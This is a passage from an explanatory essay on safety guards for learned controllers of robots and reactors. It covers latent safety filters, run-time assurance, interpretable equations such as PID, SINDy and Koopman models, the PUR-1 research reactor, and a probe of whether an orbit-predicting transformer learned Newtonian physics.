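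Lee and colleagues scored the model by running each of its commands in the simulator and counting a success if the final power came within 5 percent of the target. They preferred this to comparing the commands with recorded ones because many different commands lead to the same power. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 scenarios, the success rate over 2,000 test runs rose from 36.9 to 97.4 percent, and with the largest training set no run missed the target by more than 10 percent. Over the same range, the first bank's position differed from the recorded one by a steady average of about 27 steps out of 180 on manoeuvres that moved only that bank.

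The results also suggest that a guard could have prevented nearly all the failures without inspecting the model, by refusing any command that started both banks at the same time. Only 75 of the 2,000 commands did so, and 52 of those missed the target. The guard would also have refused the 23 that worked.

These results all come from synthetic scenarios. The main tests always started from the same rod positions, and the model gave one command per run and could not correct it. The score also depends only on the final power, so a run could pass after overshooting badly on the way. When Lee and colleagues trained a version for two sets of starting positions, 1.8 percent of runs from the new set missed by more than 10 percent, and the worst missed by 21 percent. The original test had no large errors in 2,000 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 670, at 95 percent confidence.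 The researchers present the model as one component within several layers of defence, and say that they have not yet dealt with sensor faults or abnormal operation.

A success rate also summarizes many runs. Stopping a single bad command in a plant requires checking each action before it takes effect.

### How a latent safety filter works

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced a safety filter that works directly on a latent state. The filter requires a latent world model and recordings in which people have marked the images that show a failure.

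The first component is a failure classifier, a small network that turns the latent state z into a margin ℓ(z). Training pushes the margin above a positive number δ for safe images and below −δ for failed ones:

loss = average over safe images of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over failed images of max(0, δ + ℓ(z)).

Without δ, the network could output zero for every image at no cost.

The classifier recognises a failure only once it has happened, which is too late. The filter therefore also needs a safety value V, which looks ahead:

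V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(f̂(z, a)) }.

Here f̂ is the learned predictor. V is the lowest margin the system will reach if the controller takes the best available actions from now on. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Control engineers call this kind of calculation reachability analysis.

A car is heading for a wall, and ℓ is its distance to the wall, which turns negative in a crash. Speed is measured in metres per step. In each step the controller can lower the speed by at most 1, and the car then moves at the new speed. At 4 metres and a speed of 3, full braking brings the car to 2 metres and then to 1 metre, where it stops, so V is 1. If the controller instead keeps the speed at 3 for one more step, the car is 1 metre from the wall. There ℓ is still positive, but braking would take another 3 metres, so V is −2.

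The last component is the rule for replacing an action. The filter predicts the next latent state under the proposed action and looks up its value:

- if V(f̂(z, a)) > ε, carry out the proposed action a;
- otherwise, carry out the action with the highest predicted V.

With ε at zero, the filter does not intervene until the last step at which braking can still prevent the crash, and then it brakes fully. Engineers usually set ε somewhat above zero to allow for errors and delays.

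For the car, a computer can tabulate V over all distances and speeds. That is impossible for a latent state of 544 numbers, the size in one of Nakamura and colleagues' experiments. They approximated V by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. All the trials took place inside the world model, starting from encoded recordings and running for a limited number of predicted steps. To make the repeated updates settle on one answer, they used a discounted version with γ slightly below 1:

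V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(f̂(z, a)) }.

*Model-predictive shielding* checks the controller's planned actions without a learned V. In the version Kim and colleagues used, the shield runs the next H actions through the world model and computes the probability of failure at each predicted step. If every probability is below a threshold ε, the robot carries out the first part of the plan and then checks again. Otherwise, it switches to a backup plan an engineer wrote beforehand, such as holding still.

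Shielding is easier to build, and a person chose its backup action, but the shield checks only H steps ahead. With H equal to 1, it would let the car keep its speed because the car has not crashed at 1 metre, but one step later no backup could prevent a crash. The safety value has no such horizon in principle. It also comes with its own recovery policy, which may find a manoeuvre that no engineer thought of, but that policy is also learned and can be wrong.

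### A bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested their filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. They compared a filter that used camera images and the car's heading with one that used the true position and heading. Of 250 starting states from which the car could still avoid the obstacle, the image-based filter's recovery policy kept it safe in 240, and the other filter's policy kept it safe in 246.

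The filter also depended on which actions the training data included. When the recordings contained no right turns, it classified states as unsafe if the only escape was to turn right. This error is cautious, but it blocks manoeuvres the real car could make.

A real robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The researchers trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the robot spilled sweets. They then trained a deliberately poor task policy, which grasped the bag by its closed end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in three of those 4 only a single sweet fell. The filter barely interfered with a good policy, and it slowed down a human operator swinging the bag from side to side.

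The filter still worked with bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, which come in a stiffer bag. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder treated the new bags as similar to the old ones because they look alike, while the predictor had never learned how a stiff bag moves. They say that their implementation has no formal assurances, since the world model, the classifier and the value can all contain errors.

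### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

Errors in the predictor are particularly dangerous here because the filter relies on it to detect danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a model of a simulated car was trained on data that never included a certain forbidden region. When simulating a drive into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place on the other side, so a filter built on this model would rate the drive as safe.

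Their remedy is to train several additional networks to predict the next latent state and to measure how much they disagree. Each network outputs a probability distribution. If H is a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the uncertainty is

u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution).

When all the networks predict the same wide range, the two terms are equal and u is zero, because the width comes from noise in the system and not from differences between the networks. When each network predicts a narrow range in a different place, the average of their predictions is much wider than any one of them, and u is large. This happens mostly where there was little or no training data.

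The filter then uses a new margin, with κ a positive constant:

new margin = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }.

It turns negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds the threshold ε. Because V accounts for future states, the filter steers the robot away from unfamiliar states before it reaches them.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by *conformal calibration*, which relies on ranking. Suppose that 99 held-out recordings each have an uncertainty score, and that a new recording comes from the same source. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the 95th lowest of the 99 is at most 5 percent. This holds for any distribution of scores, but only if the new recording resembles the old ones. The method therefore limits false alarms on familiar data, but not how many real hazards the filter misses.

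In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows results across 1,000 starting arrangements.

| Filter | Success (%) | Failure (%) | Ran out of time (%) | Actions replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Original latent filter | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Filter that avoids disagreement | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
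| Filter that avoids disagreement and noise | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

The new filter had a third fewer failures than the original but replaced about five times as many actions. When the researchers replayed 50 recorded collapses on a real robot playing Jenga, the tower fell less often with the new filter than with the original.

Seo and colleagues prefer the filter in the third row because counting noise as danger makes the robot too hesitant. However, this filter can overlook uncertainty that arises when the sensors miss something important. For example, if a robot cannot measure a pan's temperature, the same image may lead to several outcomes, and all the networks may learn the same wide spread of outcomes. The filter's uncertainty measure then subtracts the uncertainty caused by the missing temperature. The researchers acknowledge that a familiar state does not guarantee a correct prediction,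 and that their calibration covers only one component of the filter.

### What a colour camera cannot show

The main objection to latent filters comes from a study by Kim and colleagues, which tested what happens when the latent state lacks the quantity that matters for safety. Nakamura and Bajcsy, who were among the inventors of latent filters, also worked on the study.

In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72 degrees Celsius. The task policy left the pan on the plate, so the wax would overheat unless the filter lifted it. Kim and colleagues trained one world model and filter on colour images alone, and another on colour and infrared images. In 20 trials each, the filter trained with infrared always lifted the pan, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17.

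The colour-only filter usually intervened before the wax reached the limit, but it failed because its replacement action left the pan on the plate. When the researchers gave the colour-only model a recorded lift, it predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. On held-out recordings, 14.9 percent of its forecasts falsely predicted overheating, compared with 0.4 percent with infrared. This is probably because melted wax looks much the same when it is hot and when it has started to cool. If lifting the pan and leaving it appear equally dangerous, choosing the action with the highest V does not favour lifting.

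In one simulation, a vehicle heats up while it is on a hot plate, but the colour image shows burn marks only after it leaves. The vehicle should drive off before it overheats. The colour-only filter instead learned to stop it on the plate, where the damage never becomes visible. The vehicle still overheats, but the classifier can't detect the failure.

Kim and colleagues call this an *estimation gap*, meaning that the sensor readings do not determine whether the system is violating the safety limit now. In a *prediction gap*, the readings show a failure once it occurs but do not contain enough information to predict it.

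They studied the second problem with an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can show rice on the plate but not inside the bottle. The researchers switched off the shield's interventions and let a policy tip a full bottle 50 times. Each time, they recorded how likely the world model had rated a spill for the actions that caused it. The camera-only model put the probability below 0.2 in more than half of the trials. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, the probability was below 0.2 in one trial.

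Even a well-chosen filter can produce either result. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a filter on a latent state can distinguish situations only by the information the encoder keeps. If a hot pan and a cool pan have the same latent state, the filter must give them the same value and choose the same action for both. It will either leave a hot pan on the plate or lift a cool one unnecessarily. Training V better can change which mistake the filter makes but cannot eliminate both.

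### Measuring the gaps

An engineer would want to find such a gap before the robot burns anything. For estimation gaps, Kim and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much an observation X reduces the uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains once X is known. The researchers can't measure the true probabilities or H(Y | X) directly, so they train a linear probe on the encoder's output to predict the probability of each label. The probe's average log loss is at least as large as H(Y | X), so subtracting it from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. They divide the result by H(Y), so 0 means the observation gives no information about the label and 1 means it fully determines the label.

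For the wax, colour images scored 0.221 and infrared images 0.801. Their accuracies were much closer, at 87 and 97 percent, but accuracy is misleading when failures are rare. If 15 percent of images show overheated wax, a probe that always predicts "safe" is right 85 percent of the time but provides no information.

A low score is as ambiguous as any other poor probe result. There can also be a prediction gap even when the score is high. In the rice task, for example, camera images scored 0.962 because they clearly show whether rice has already spilled.

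For prediction gaps, the researchers therefore run the world model 16 steps ahead on recorded actions and compare its safety forecasts with what happened. An overall score can hide the problem here too. On the rice recordings, the F1 scores were 0.988 for the camera-only model and 0.991 for the model with touch, but when the two disagreed, the model with touch was right about three times out of four.

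### Two remedies and their cost

For the wax, Kim and colleagues used infrared images only during training. The third world model received colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image. With the colour camera alone, its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

This improved the model's predictions of the effects of actions, raising the F1 score from 0.899 to 0.943, compared with 0.986 for the model with infrared input. The temperature was still not visible in the new encoder's representation, whose mutual information score was 0.15, no better than before. The model probably learned from the infrared targets that lifting a pan cools it, even though it could not estimate the pan's temperature.

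So the filter had a good response but poor information about when to use it, and it had to intervene early. Assuming brightness in the infrared image rises evenly with temperature over the camera's range, the filter with infrared input intervened at about 71 degrees on average, and the filter trained with infrared but running without it intervened at about 67. TheSECOND filter's timing also varied almost three times as much. Lifting wax a few degrees early does little harm, but a plant that shuts down early and unpredictably may lose a lot of money, and its operators may start to override the guard.

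For the rice, the researchers left the world model unchanged and used conformal calibration on the 50 recorded spills to change the shield's threshold, aiming to let through at most 12 percent of future spills. They set the threshold at the sixth-lowest predicted probability among the recorded spills because, by the rank argument, a new spill's probability has at most a 6 in 51 chance, or 11.8 percent, of falling below it. The threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

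| Share of pours the shield stopped (%) | Full bottle | Empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 86 | 82 |
| Camera and touch | 86 | 40 |

Both shields let through 14 percent of the spills, close to the target. But the camera-only shield stopped almost as many harmless pours as dangerous ones. It still could not distinguish a full bottle from an empty one, so calibration made it safer by making it block nearly every pour. The model with touch could often distinguish them, so its shield allowed 60 percent of the pours from an empty bottle.

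Unlike Seo and colleagues' calibration, this one limits missed hazards, because its examples were spills. Collecting those examples meant spilling rice 50 times. A plant could not collect 50 real reactor accidents, so it would have to calibrate on simulated ones, and the limit would hold only to the extent that the simulator resembles the plant.

Later work adjusts the filter's caution while the robot runs. *When World Models Lie* (2026) measures the errors in the world model's recent predictions and uses them to set the size of a region around each new prediction. The filter then takes the lowest safety value within that region, so it becomes more cautious when the model has been wrong. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) also chooses actions robustly in latent space. It reports better safety even in a simulated system without random disturbances,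 where all the uncertainty came from limited observations and an imperfect model. These methods can help when an error appears in the latent state. If the latent state contains no information about temperature, the model's predictions may keep matching the encoded images while the wax overheats.

### A guard with its own thermometer

The guard can read its own sensor and apply a simple physical model instead of using the controller's latent state. Engineers call this arrangement *run-time assurance*. An unverified controller runs the system as long as the guard, a simple monitor, can verify that a trusted backup could still keep the system safe. The guard switches control to the backup just before that stops being true.

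For the wax, the whole monitor could be one inequality. Let T be the thermometer reading, e its largest error, h the fastest rate at which the plate can heat the wax, t₁ the time between checks, t₂ the time needed to lift the pan, and c the most that the wax can still warm up after lifting. The pan may stay on the plate as long as

T + e + h(t₁ + t₂) + c < 72.

Suppose the thermometer is accurate to 0.5 degrees, the plate heats the wax by at most 0.5 degrees per second, the monitor checks every half second, lifting takes 2 seconds, and the wax can warm by another degree afterwards. These allowances add up to 2.75 degrees, so the robot has to lift the pan when the reading reaches 69.25 degrees. The guarantee holds whatever the learned controller computes, and an engineer can check it on paper.

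Kim and colleagues' robot could have used such a guard without a world model. They labelled failures by the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image, and a threshold on that number could have triggered the lift. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence against guarding through an uninformative latent state, but much weaker evidence against guarding actions in general.

But this reply partly supports the argument for readable variables, because the guard relies on one quantity, the temperature, that has a name, a unit and a sensor. The engineers have moved the readable variable from the model to the monitor. That is much less work than grounding an entire latent state, since the monitor needs only the few quantities that define the safety limits.

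The guard's sensor also has to measure the dangerous quantity itself, with a known error. It should be independent of the controller's sensors, because otherwise one drifting thermometer could give both the same wrong reading. The bound h has to hold for every action the controller might take and every fault the guard is meant to cover. If someone replaces the hotplate with a stronger one, the inequality no longer provides protection, even though it still looks correct.

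Some hazards do not meet these conditions. A force sensor in the robot's wrist could show that the bottle is full, and a cautious guard could then forbid any steep tilt. But no sensor directly detects that the bag of sweets is about to spill, and no short equation predicts it, which is why Nakamura and colleagues learned the limit from images. If no instrument measures the dangerous quantity directly, the guard has to estimate it from other readings, and its safety depends on that estimate much as a latent filter's does.

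The backup action can also be unsafe. Lifting a pan is quick and nearly always safe, although lifting it too fast could spill the wax. A drone cannot stop its motors in flight, and a reactor still needs cooling after its control rods have shut down the chain reaction. In such systems the guard has to intervene while a safe recovery is still possible, so it needs a model of the recovery as well as of the danger.

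## Controlling only with equations that people can read

The guard that lifts the wax pan relies on one inequality, and an engineer can check every number in it. Supporters of the strictest of the five positions want the controller itself to be checkable in the same way. They argue that where a failure would be catastrophic, the control loop should contain only models that a person can read from beginning to end.

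Nuclear plants mostly work this way already. Rigby, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control*, describe current nuclear control systems as typically classical, often with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. If e is the gap between the target and the measured power, a PID controller computes

command = K₁ × e + K₂ × (e summed over time) + K₃ × (rate of change of e).

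The three gains fully specify the controller. If K₁ is 5 rod steps per percent and the power is 2 percent too low, the first term moves the rods by 10 steps.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for the strict position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She wrote mainly about courts and hospitals, and argued against keeping an opaque model and adding a second, simpler model to explain its outputs.

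Rudin's first premise is that the second model must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the original on every input, nobody would need the original. If it matches on 90 percent of inputs, one explanation in ten is for an output the original did not give. Even where the outputs agree, the original may have computed them differently.

An explanation can also be correct but leave out too much. A saliency map marks the pixels that most affected an image classifier's answer, but it doesn't show how the classifier used them. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same.

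Rudin's next premise is that the people who use a model's output often have information that the model lacks, and that they have to notice when its inputs are wrong. US courts have used a secret risk score computed from a long questionnaire, and Rudin reports that typing errors in the answers sometimes affected decisions. A wrong input is much easier to spot in a formula that has only three.

For control, Rudin's most important premise is that a readable model need not be less accurate. Her evidence comes largely from data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of past offences, where simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. She also argues more generally that when many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one is readable. If she is right, an opaque model in a high-stakes role has no advantage that would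 justify its risks.

Her criticism of explanations applies only partly to the inspection methods used on physical models. When MacMillan and Ouellette changed GraphCast's cyclone feature, they tested the original model rather than a simpler substitute. But they explained only one feature among thousands, so her complaint that explanations leave out detail still holds. Her premise about accuracy is well supported when the inputs come from thermometers and flow meters, but much less certain when they come from cameras.

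Some engineers still make Rudin's choice, even in projects that rely heavily on AI. *GURU* (2026) presents a system of AI agents for engineering work, and one of its prototypes is a simulated microreactor with a nominal power of 100 kilowatts. Rotating drums around the core regulate the power. At each step, the controller uses a short set of reactor equations to simulate many sequences of drum movements, then scores them on power error, temperature and safety limits, and smoothness. *GURU* describes the model as "physics in reduced form, not a learned approximation of it". An engineer could recompute the forecast behind the chosen sequence, though nobody could guess that sequence by reading the equations.

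### Finding the equation in recorded data

When engineers have no equation to start from, they can look for one in recorded data using sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced in 2016. The method assumes that only a few terms in the equation matter.

For the pendulum, the engineer records the angle, the angular velocity and the torque, estimates the acceleration, and writes down a library of candidate terms:

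θ̈ = c₁ + c₂θ + c₃θ³ + c₄ sin θ + c₅θ̇ + c₆u.

An ordinary least-squares fit gives a first value for every coefficient. The method then deletes each term whose coefficient is smaller than a threshold, refits the rest, and repeats until no more terms drop out. Suppose that g/L is 10, that 1/(mL²) is 2, and that the recordings include wide swings. The first fit might be

θ̈ = 0.03 − 0.06θ + 0.01θ³ − 9.93 sin θ + 0.02θ̇ + 1.99u.

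With a threshold of 0.1, only sin θ and u remain, and the second fit gives θ̈ = −10.0 sin θ + 2.0u, which is correct. However, the threshold removes small real terms as well as spurious ones. If friction at the pivot added a term of −0.05θ̇, the same step would delete it. The model's pendulum would then swing forever, while the real one would lose more than three quarters of its amplitude in a minute.

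Noise does more damage, because the acceleration usually comes from differences between measured angles. With fifty pictures a second, the estimate is

(θ₁ − 2θ₂ + θ₃) / 0.02²,

so random errors of 0.001 radians in the angles become errors of about 6 radians per second squared. In swings of up to 0.5 radians, gravity itself never produces more than 4.8. Smoothing and longer recordings reduce the error, and later versions of SINDy avoid the second difference by fitting integrals. Even so, some candidates are very hard to separate. The table compares three equations for the pendulum with its motor off, in radians per second squared.

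| Equation for θ̈ | Largest error in swings up to 0.5 rad | Prediction at 2 rad | Prediction at upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 sin θ (true) | 0 | −9.1 | 0 |
| −9.75θ | 0.08 | −19.5 | −30.6 |
| −10θ + 1.67θ³ | 0.003 | −6.6 | 20.4 |

A noisy recording of gentle swings could easily lead SINDy to either of the wrong equations. All three are easy to read, so readability does not protect against this mistake. Symbolic regression has the same problem. It builds formulas freely instead of choosing from a library, and researchers have also used it to write out the forces implied by a transformer's predictions. Rudin considers it an advantage to have many good models, since one of them is then more likely to be readable. For a controller, having many is also dangerous, because the models agree only where there are data.

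Supporters of readable equations can reply that an engineer can see where two equations disagree and choose an experiment to decide between them. In this example, one swing to 2 radians would be enough. If two neural networks disagreed in the same way, the engineer would have to search for the disagreement by running both. In a plant, however, the deciding experiment may not be allowed.

### Learning the coordinates along with the equation

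SINDy needs an angle, and a camera supplies pixels. In 2019 Kathleen Champion, Bethany Lusch, Kutz and Brunton joined the method to an autoencoder. If z is the latent state of a picture x, x̂ the rebuilt picture, and F(z) the library equation with coefficients c, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁‖ż − F(z)‖² + λ₂‖ẋ − (change in the picture implied by F(z))‖² + λ₃ Σ|c|.

The first term preserves the information in the picture. The second makes the latent numbers follow the equation, where the chain rule gives ż from the picture's rate of change. The third makes the equation also account for how the pixels change, and the last favours few, small coefficients. For a pendulum, accelerations replace the rates.

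Preferring short equations can help determine the coordinate. If sin z is in the library and the swings are wide, the equation for z = θ needs only one term. For z = 2θ, the equation is z̈ = −20 sin(z/2), and because sin(z/2) is not in the library, it would take several terms to approximate. Training therefore favours the angle in radians, although it cannot determine the sign, because −θ obeys the same equation as θ.

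This help disappears when the swings are small. The equation is then z̈ = −10z, which holds for the angle, any multiple of the angle, the angular velocity, and any linear mixture of the two. A person can therefore read the equation easily and still not know what z is. A few labelled pictures would be enough to identify z, as they are for other linear mixtures.

Readable equations would not make the encoder readable. If glare on the lens shifts z by 0.1, the equation will start its forecast from the wrong angle, even if the equation itself is correct. On the strict view, this is enough to keep such a model out of a safety-critical control loop unless a separate instrument measures the angle. Hamiltonian networks that work from images have the same weakness.

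Koopman models look for coordinates in which the motion is linear. They take their name from the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who showed in 1931 that a nonlinear system becomes linear if one follows functions of its state, usually infinitely many, instead of the state itself. In a few cases a short list is enough. Take the system

x′ = 0.9x

y′ = 0.5y + x².

The x² term makes the system nonlinear. But if we define w = x², then w′ = 0.81w and y′ = 0.5y + w, so x, y and w together follow linear rules. The factors 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81 are all below 1, so all three variables decay to zero.

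An engineer can read oscillations in the same way. Suppose a model of a pendulum with slight friction multiplies the swing's amplitude by 0.9995 and advances its phase by 0.0632 radians every 0.02 seconds. The growth rate is ln(0.9995)/0.02, or −0.025 per second, and the frequency is 0.0632/0.02, or 3.16 radians per second, which gives a period of about two seconds. If the amplitude factor were above 1, the engineer would know before running any forecast that the swings would grow.

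Linear models also suit control because standard methods can quickly find good actions with them. Daniel Bruder and colleagues showed this in 2019 on a physical, air-driven soft robot arm, which is hard to describe with textbook mechanics. Their Koopman controller followed every test path more accurately than a controller that used an ordinary linear model.

However, a short list of functions rarely gives an exact linear model. A pendulum that swings out to 90 degrees takes 18 percent longer per swing than one that barely moves, but a finite linear model has a fixed set of frequencies that don't change with the size of the swing. Developers can add more functions or train a neural network to find better ones. With a neural network, the growth rates stay readable, but the functions they apply to may not.

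### Readable equations at a reactor

PUR-1 is a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. According to Curtiss-Wright's *Digital Control System Purdue University*, its licensed power recently rose from 1 to 10 kilowatts. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a set of models that run alongside the reactor and take in its measurements. Among them are the point-kinetics equations, which treat the core as a single point:

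dn/dt = ((ρ − β)/Λ) n + λ₁C₁ + … + λ₆C₆

dCᵢ/dt = (βᵢ/Λ) n − λᵢCᵢ.

Here n is the number of neutrons, which sets the power. Most neutrons appear at the moment of fission, but a fraction β, 0.75 percent at PUR-1, appears later, when six groups of fission products, Cᵢ, decay at rates λᵢ. Λ is the time from one generation of neutrons to the next. The rods change the reactivity ρ, which is zero at steady power.

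The bracket ρ − β contains the most important safety fact about the reactor. While ρ is below β, the first term is negative, and sustained growth depends on the slower delayed neutrons. Once ρ exceeds β, the prompt neutrons multiply without them, on a timescale of microseconds to a tenth of a millisecond. An engineer can read this from the equation, even though recordings of normal operation contain no example of it.

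The equations also give an alarm with a known false-alarm rate. The twin squares the gap between a Kalman filter's prediction and the reading, then divides by the variance the filter expects. If the errors are Gaussian, the result exceeds 3.84 by chance 5 percent of the time. A prediction of 5.00 kilowatts, a reading of 5.10 and a standard deviation of 0.04 give 6.25, which raises the alarm. Operators would soon lose patience with one false alarm in twenty checks, so the twin's developers suggest watching the rate of alarms over time.

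Equations that people can read may still be imprecise. The point-kinetics model differed from the recorded neutron population by 6.9 percent on average, and the whole twin's power predictions were off by 9.2 percent over two startup and shutdown cycles. The developers attribute the second figure mainly to possible errors in the curves that relate rod position to reactivity, which engineers can measure again, and to errors passed between models.

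Other equations are readable but too slow to solve. The simulation of neutrons throughout the core initially took about two hours per run, so the developers trained a neural network to imitate it. The network differed from the simulation by 3.6 percent on average, but by up to 70 percent in some places, mainly near the rods, the neutron source and the edges, where small values inflate the percentage. Its average error was 17.8 percent when compared with measurements from gold foils at the core boundary. In the reported demonstration, the network informed the operator but did not control any equipment, so even the strict view would allow this use.

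Lee and colleagues report the clearest numbers against relying only on readable equations. In their simulated reactor, a controller with a single gain missed the target power by a median of 7.1 percent. Its 95th-percentile error was about 22 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for their language model. Because one gain for all manoeuvres is a weak baseline, they also built a version with six gains, chosen by the size and direction of the power change, which is still readable.

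Piccinini and colleagues object more generally that simplifying assumptions and unmodelled effects limit the accuracy of hand-written models. This objection is strongest for objects like the soft bag of sweets, for which nobody has a short equation, whereas the equation for a reactor's total power has existed for decades.

### What US plants use, and what Purdue tested

Commercial nuclear plants in the United States have adopted AI mainly for documents. In August 2026, the company Atomic Canyon and three industry groups announced that an assistant called NIVA was available across the fleet (Axios, *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, 2026). NIVA answers questions from technical and regulatory documents and searches past operating experience (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*). Its answers cite the records, so staff can check them (Nuclear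 Engineering International).

A third function, for troubleshooting, was still in development at the launch, although slides from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) had scheduled it for the second quarter of 2026. None of the three functions moves a rod or a valve. The regulator, the NRC, has no separate regime for such tools and evaluates them within the activities it already oversees, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About AI*.

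The Purdue test went further. In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced that a team had used computers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia to adjust PUR-1's power remotely and automatically. Nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand. People could cite this as a success for equations, given the models in the reactor's digital twin, or as a success for AI.

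The team used two controllers. Idaho National Laboratory calls the first a digital control loop but doesn't give its formula. The second added a reinforcement learning model. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* lists PID, reinforcement learning and predictive control as options for the rod, so the first loop may have been PID, but neither account confirms it. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the learned model as simulating the reactor's physics. The laboratory says instead that the model ran inside software that simulates the physics, and a policy trained in a physical simulator can be as opaque as any other.

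The second stage therefore belongs with the guarded controllers, not the readable ones. Its commands reached only an auxiliary rod, which makes small changes in reactivity and has a control system separate from the reactor's. A one-way link carries data out of the reactor's system. The reactor's safety systems could override the second stage throughout, and Curtiss-Wright notes that the reactor trips automatically when certain parameters exceed their limits.

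The task was also modest, since the controllers only had to smooth small fluctuations in the power of a 10-kilowatt reactor. Both controllers worked on the same reactor, so the test could have shown whether the learned one outperformed the simpler loop, but the laboratory's announcement gives no figures for either.

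## Whether accurate prediction brings the correct physics with it

Engineers who let a model learn freely usually expect that it must learn the correct physics to forecast accurately. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes both sides of this argument. Supporters say that predicting the next frame of a film requires some knowledge of how objects move and fall, or how juice colours a glass of water. They add that video models may learn mechanics by predicting images, as language models learned grammar by predicting text. Sceptics answer that a model trained only by observation has no data on the effects of interventions, so it can hardly tell causes from correlations. They also say it may forecast well by reproducing patterns common in its training data.

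Astronomy shows why a controller needs more than accurate prediction. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move on ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, and his laws also cover a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway round its orbit. A forecaster can rely on Kepler's ellipses as long as nothing pushes the planet, but a controller pushes things, so it needs something closer to Newton's laws.

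### A transformer that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. The network received the planets' positions at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. On new systems, its forecasts had an R² above 0.9999. Even a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets stayed where they were.

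Vafa and colleagues taught the network new quantities from a few examples and examined how it extended them to other cases, rather than probing its latent state. They call this method an inductive bias probe, because *inductive bias* refers to the assumptions that shape how a learning system generalizes from little data. If a network represents orbits by mass, position and velocity, the way it extends a new quantity should depend on those three.

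The simplest version concerns a walker on a line, who starts at position 1 and moves one step right (R) or left (L). The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR ends at position 3. The researchers first train a network to predict the walker's next move. They then toss a coin to label each position 0 or 1, train the network briefly on 100 labelled sequences, and record its predictions for other sequences. They do this 100 times with new coin tosses. Four rounds might give these predictions:

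| Round | R (position 2) | RRL (position 2) | RR (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The probe computes two scores:

respecting states = share of equal predictions for sequences in the same state

distinguishing states = 1 − share of equal predictions for sequences in different states.

R and RRL agree in three of the four rounds, so the first score is 0.75. RR agrees with R three times and with RRL twice, which leaves three disagreements in eight comparisons, so the second score is 0.375. A network that always predicted 1 would get a perfect first score and a second score of zero. Even a perfect learner would get about 0.5 on the second, because the coin gives two positions the same label half the time. The researchers therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect.

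On a line with five positions, the transformer always ranked a legal next move highest, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting positions and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92 after the same training.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks mainly separate states that allow different next moves. Positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same moves, and the networks treated them as more alike than positions with different legal moves. Similarly, a network they trained to reconstruct an Othello board from the moves played often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The equivalent in a plant would be two conditions that produce the same readings for the next second but different ones a minute later.

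Learning to predict moves still raised the transformer's accuracy at a new task, judging which colour had more tiles on the board, from 75 to 96 percent. A network can therefore learn a lot that transfers to new tasks without organising its knowledge by the true state.

For the orbits, the new quantities were linear functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

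### The law of gravity that the network implied

Newton's law gives the force between a star of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at a distance r as

F = G m₁m₂/r².

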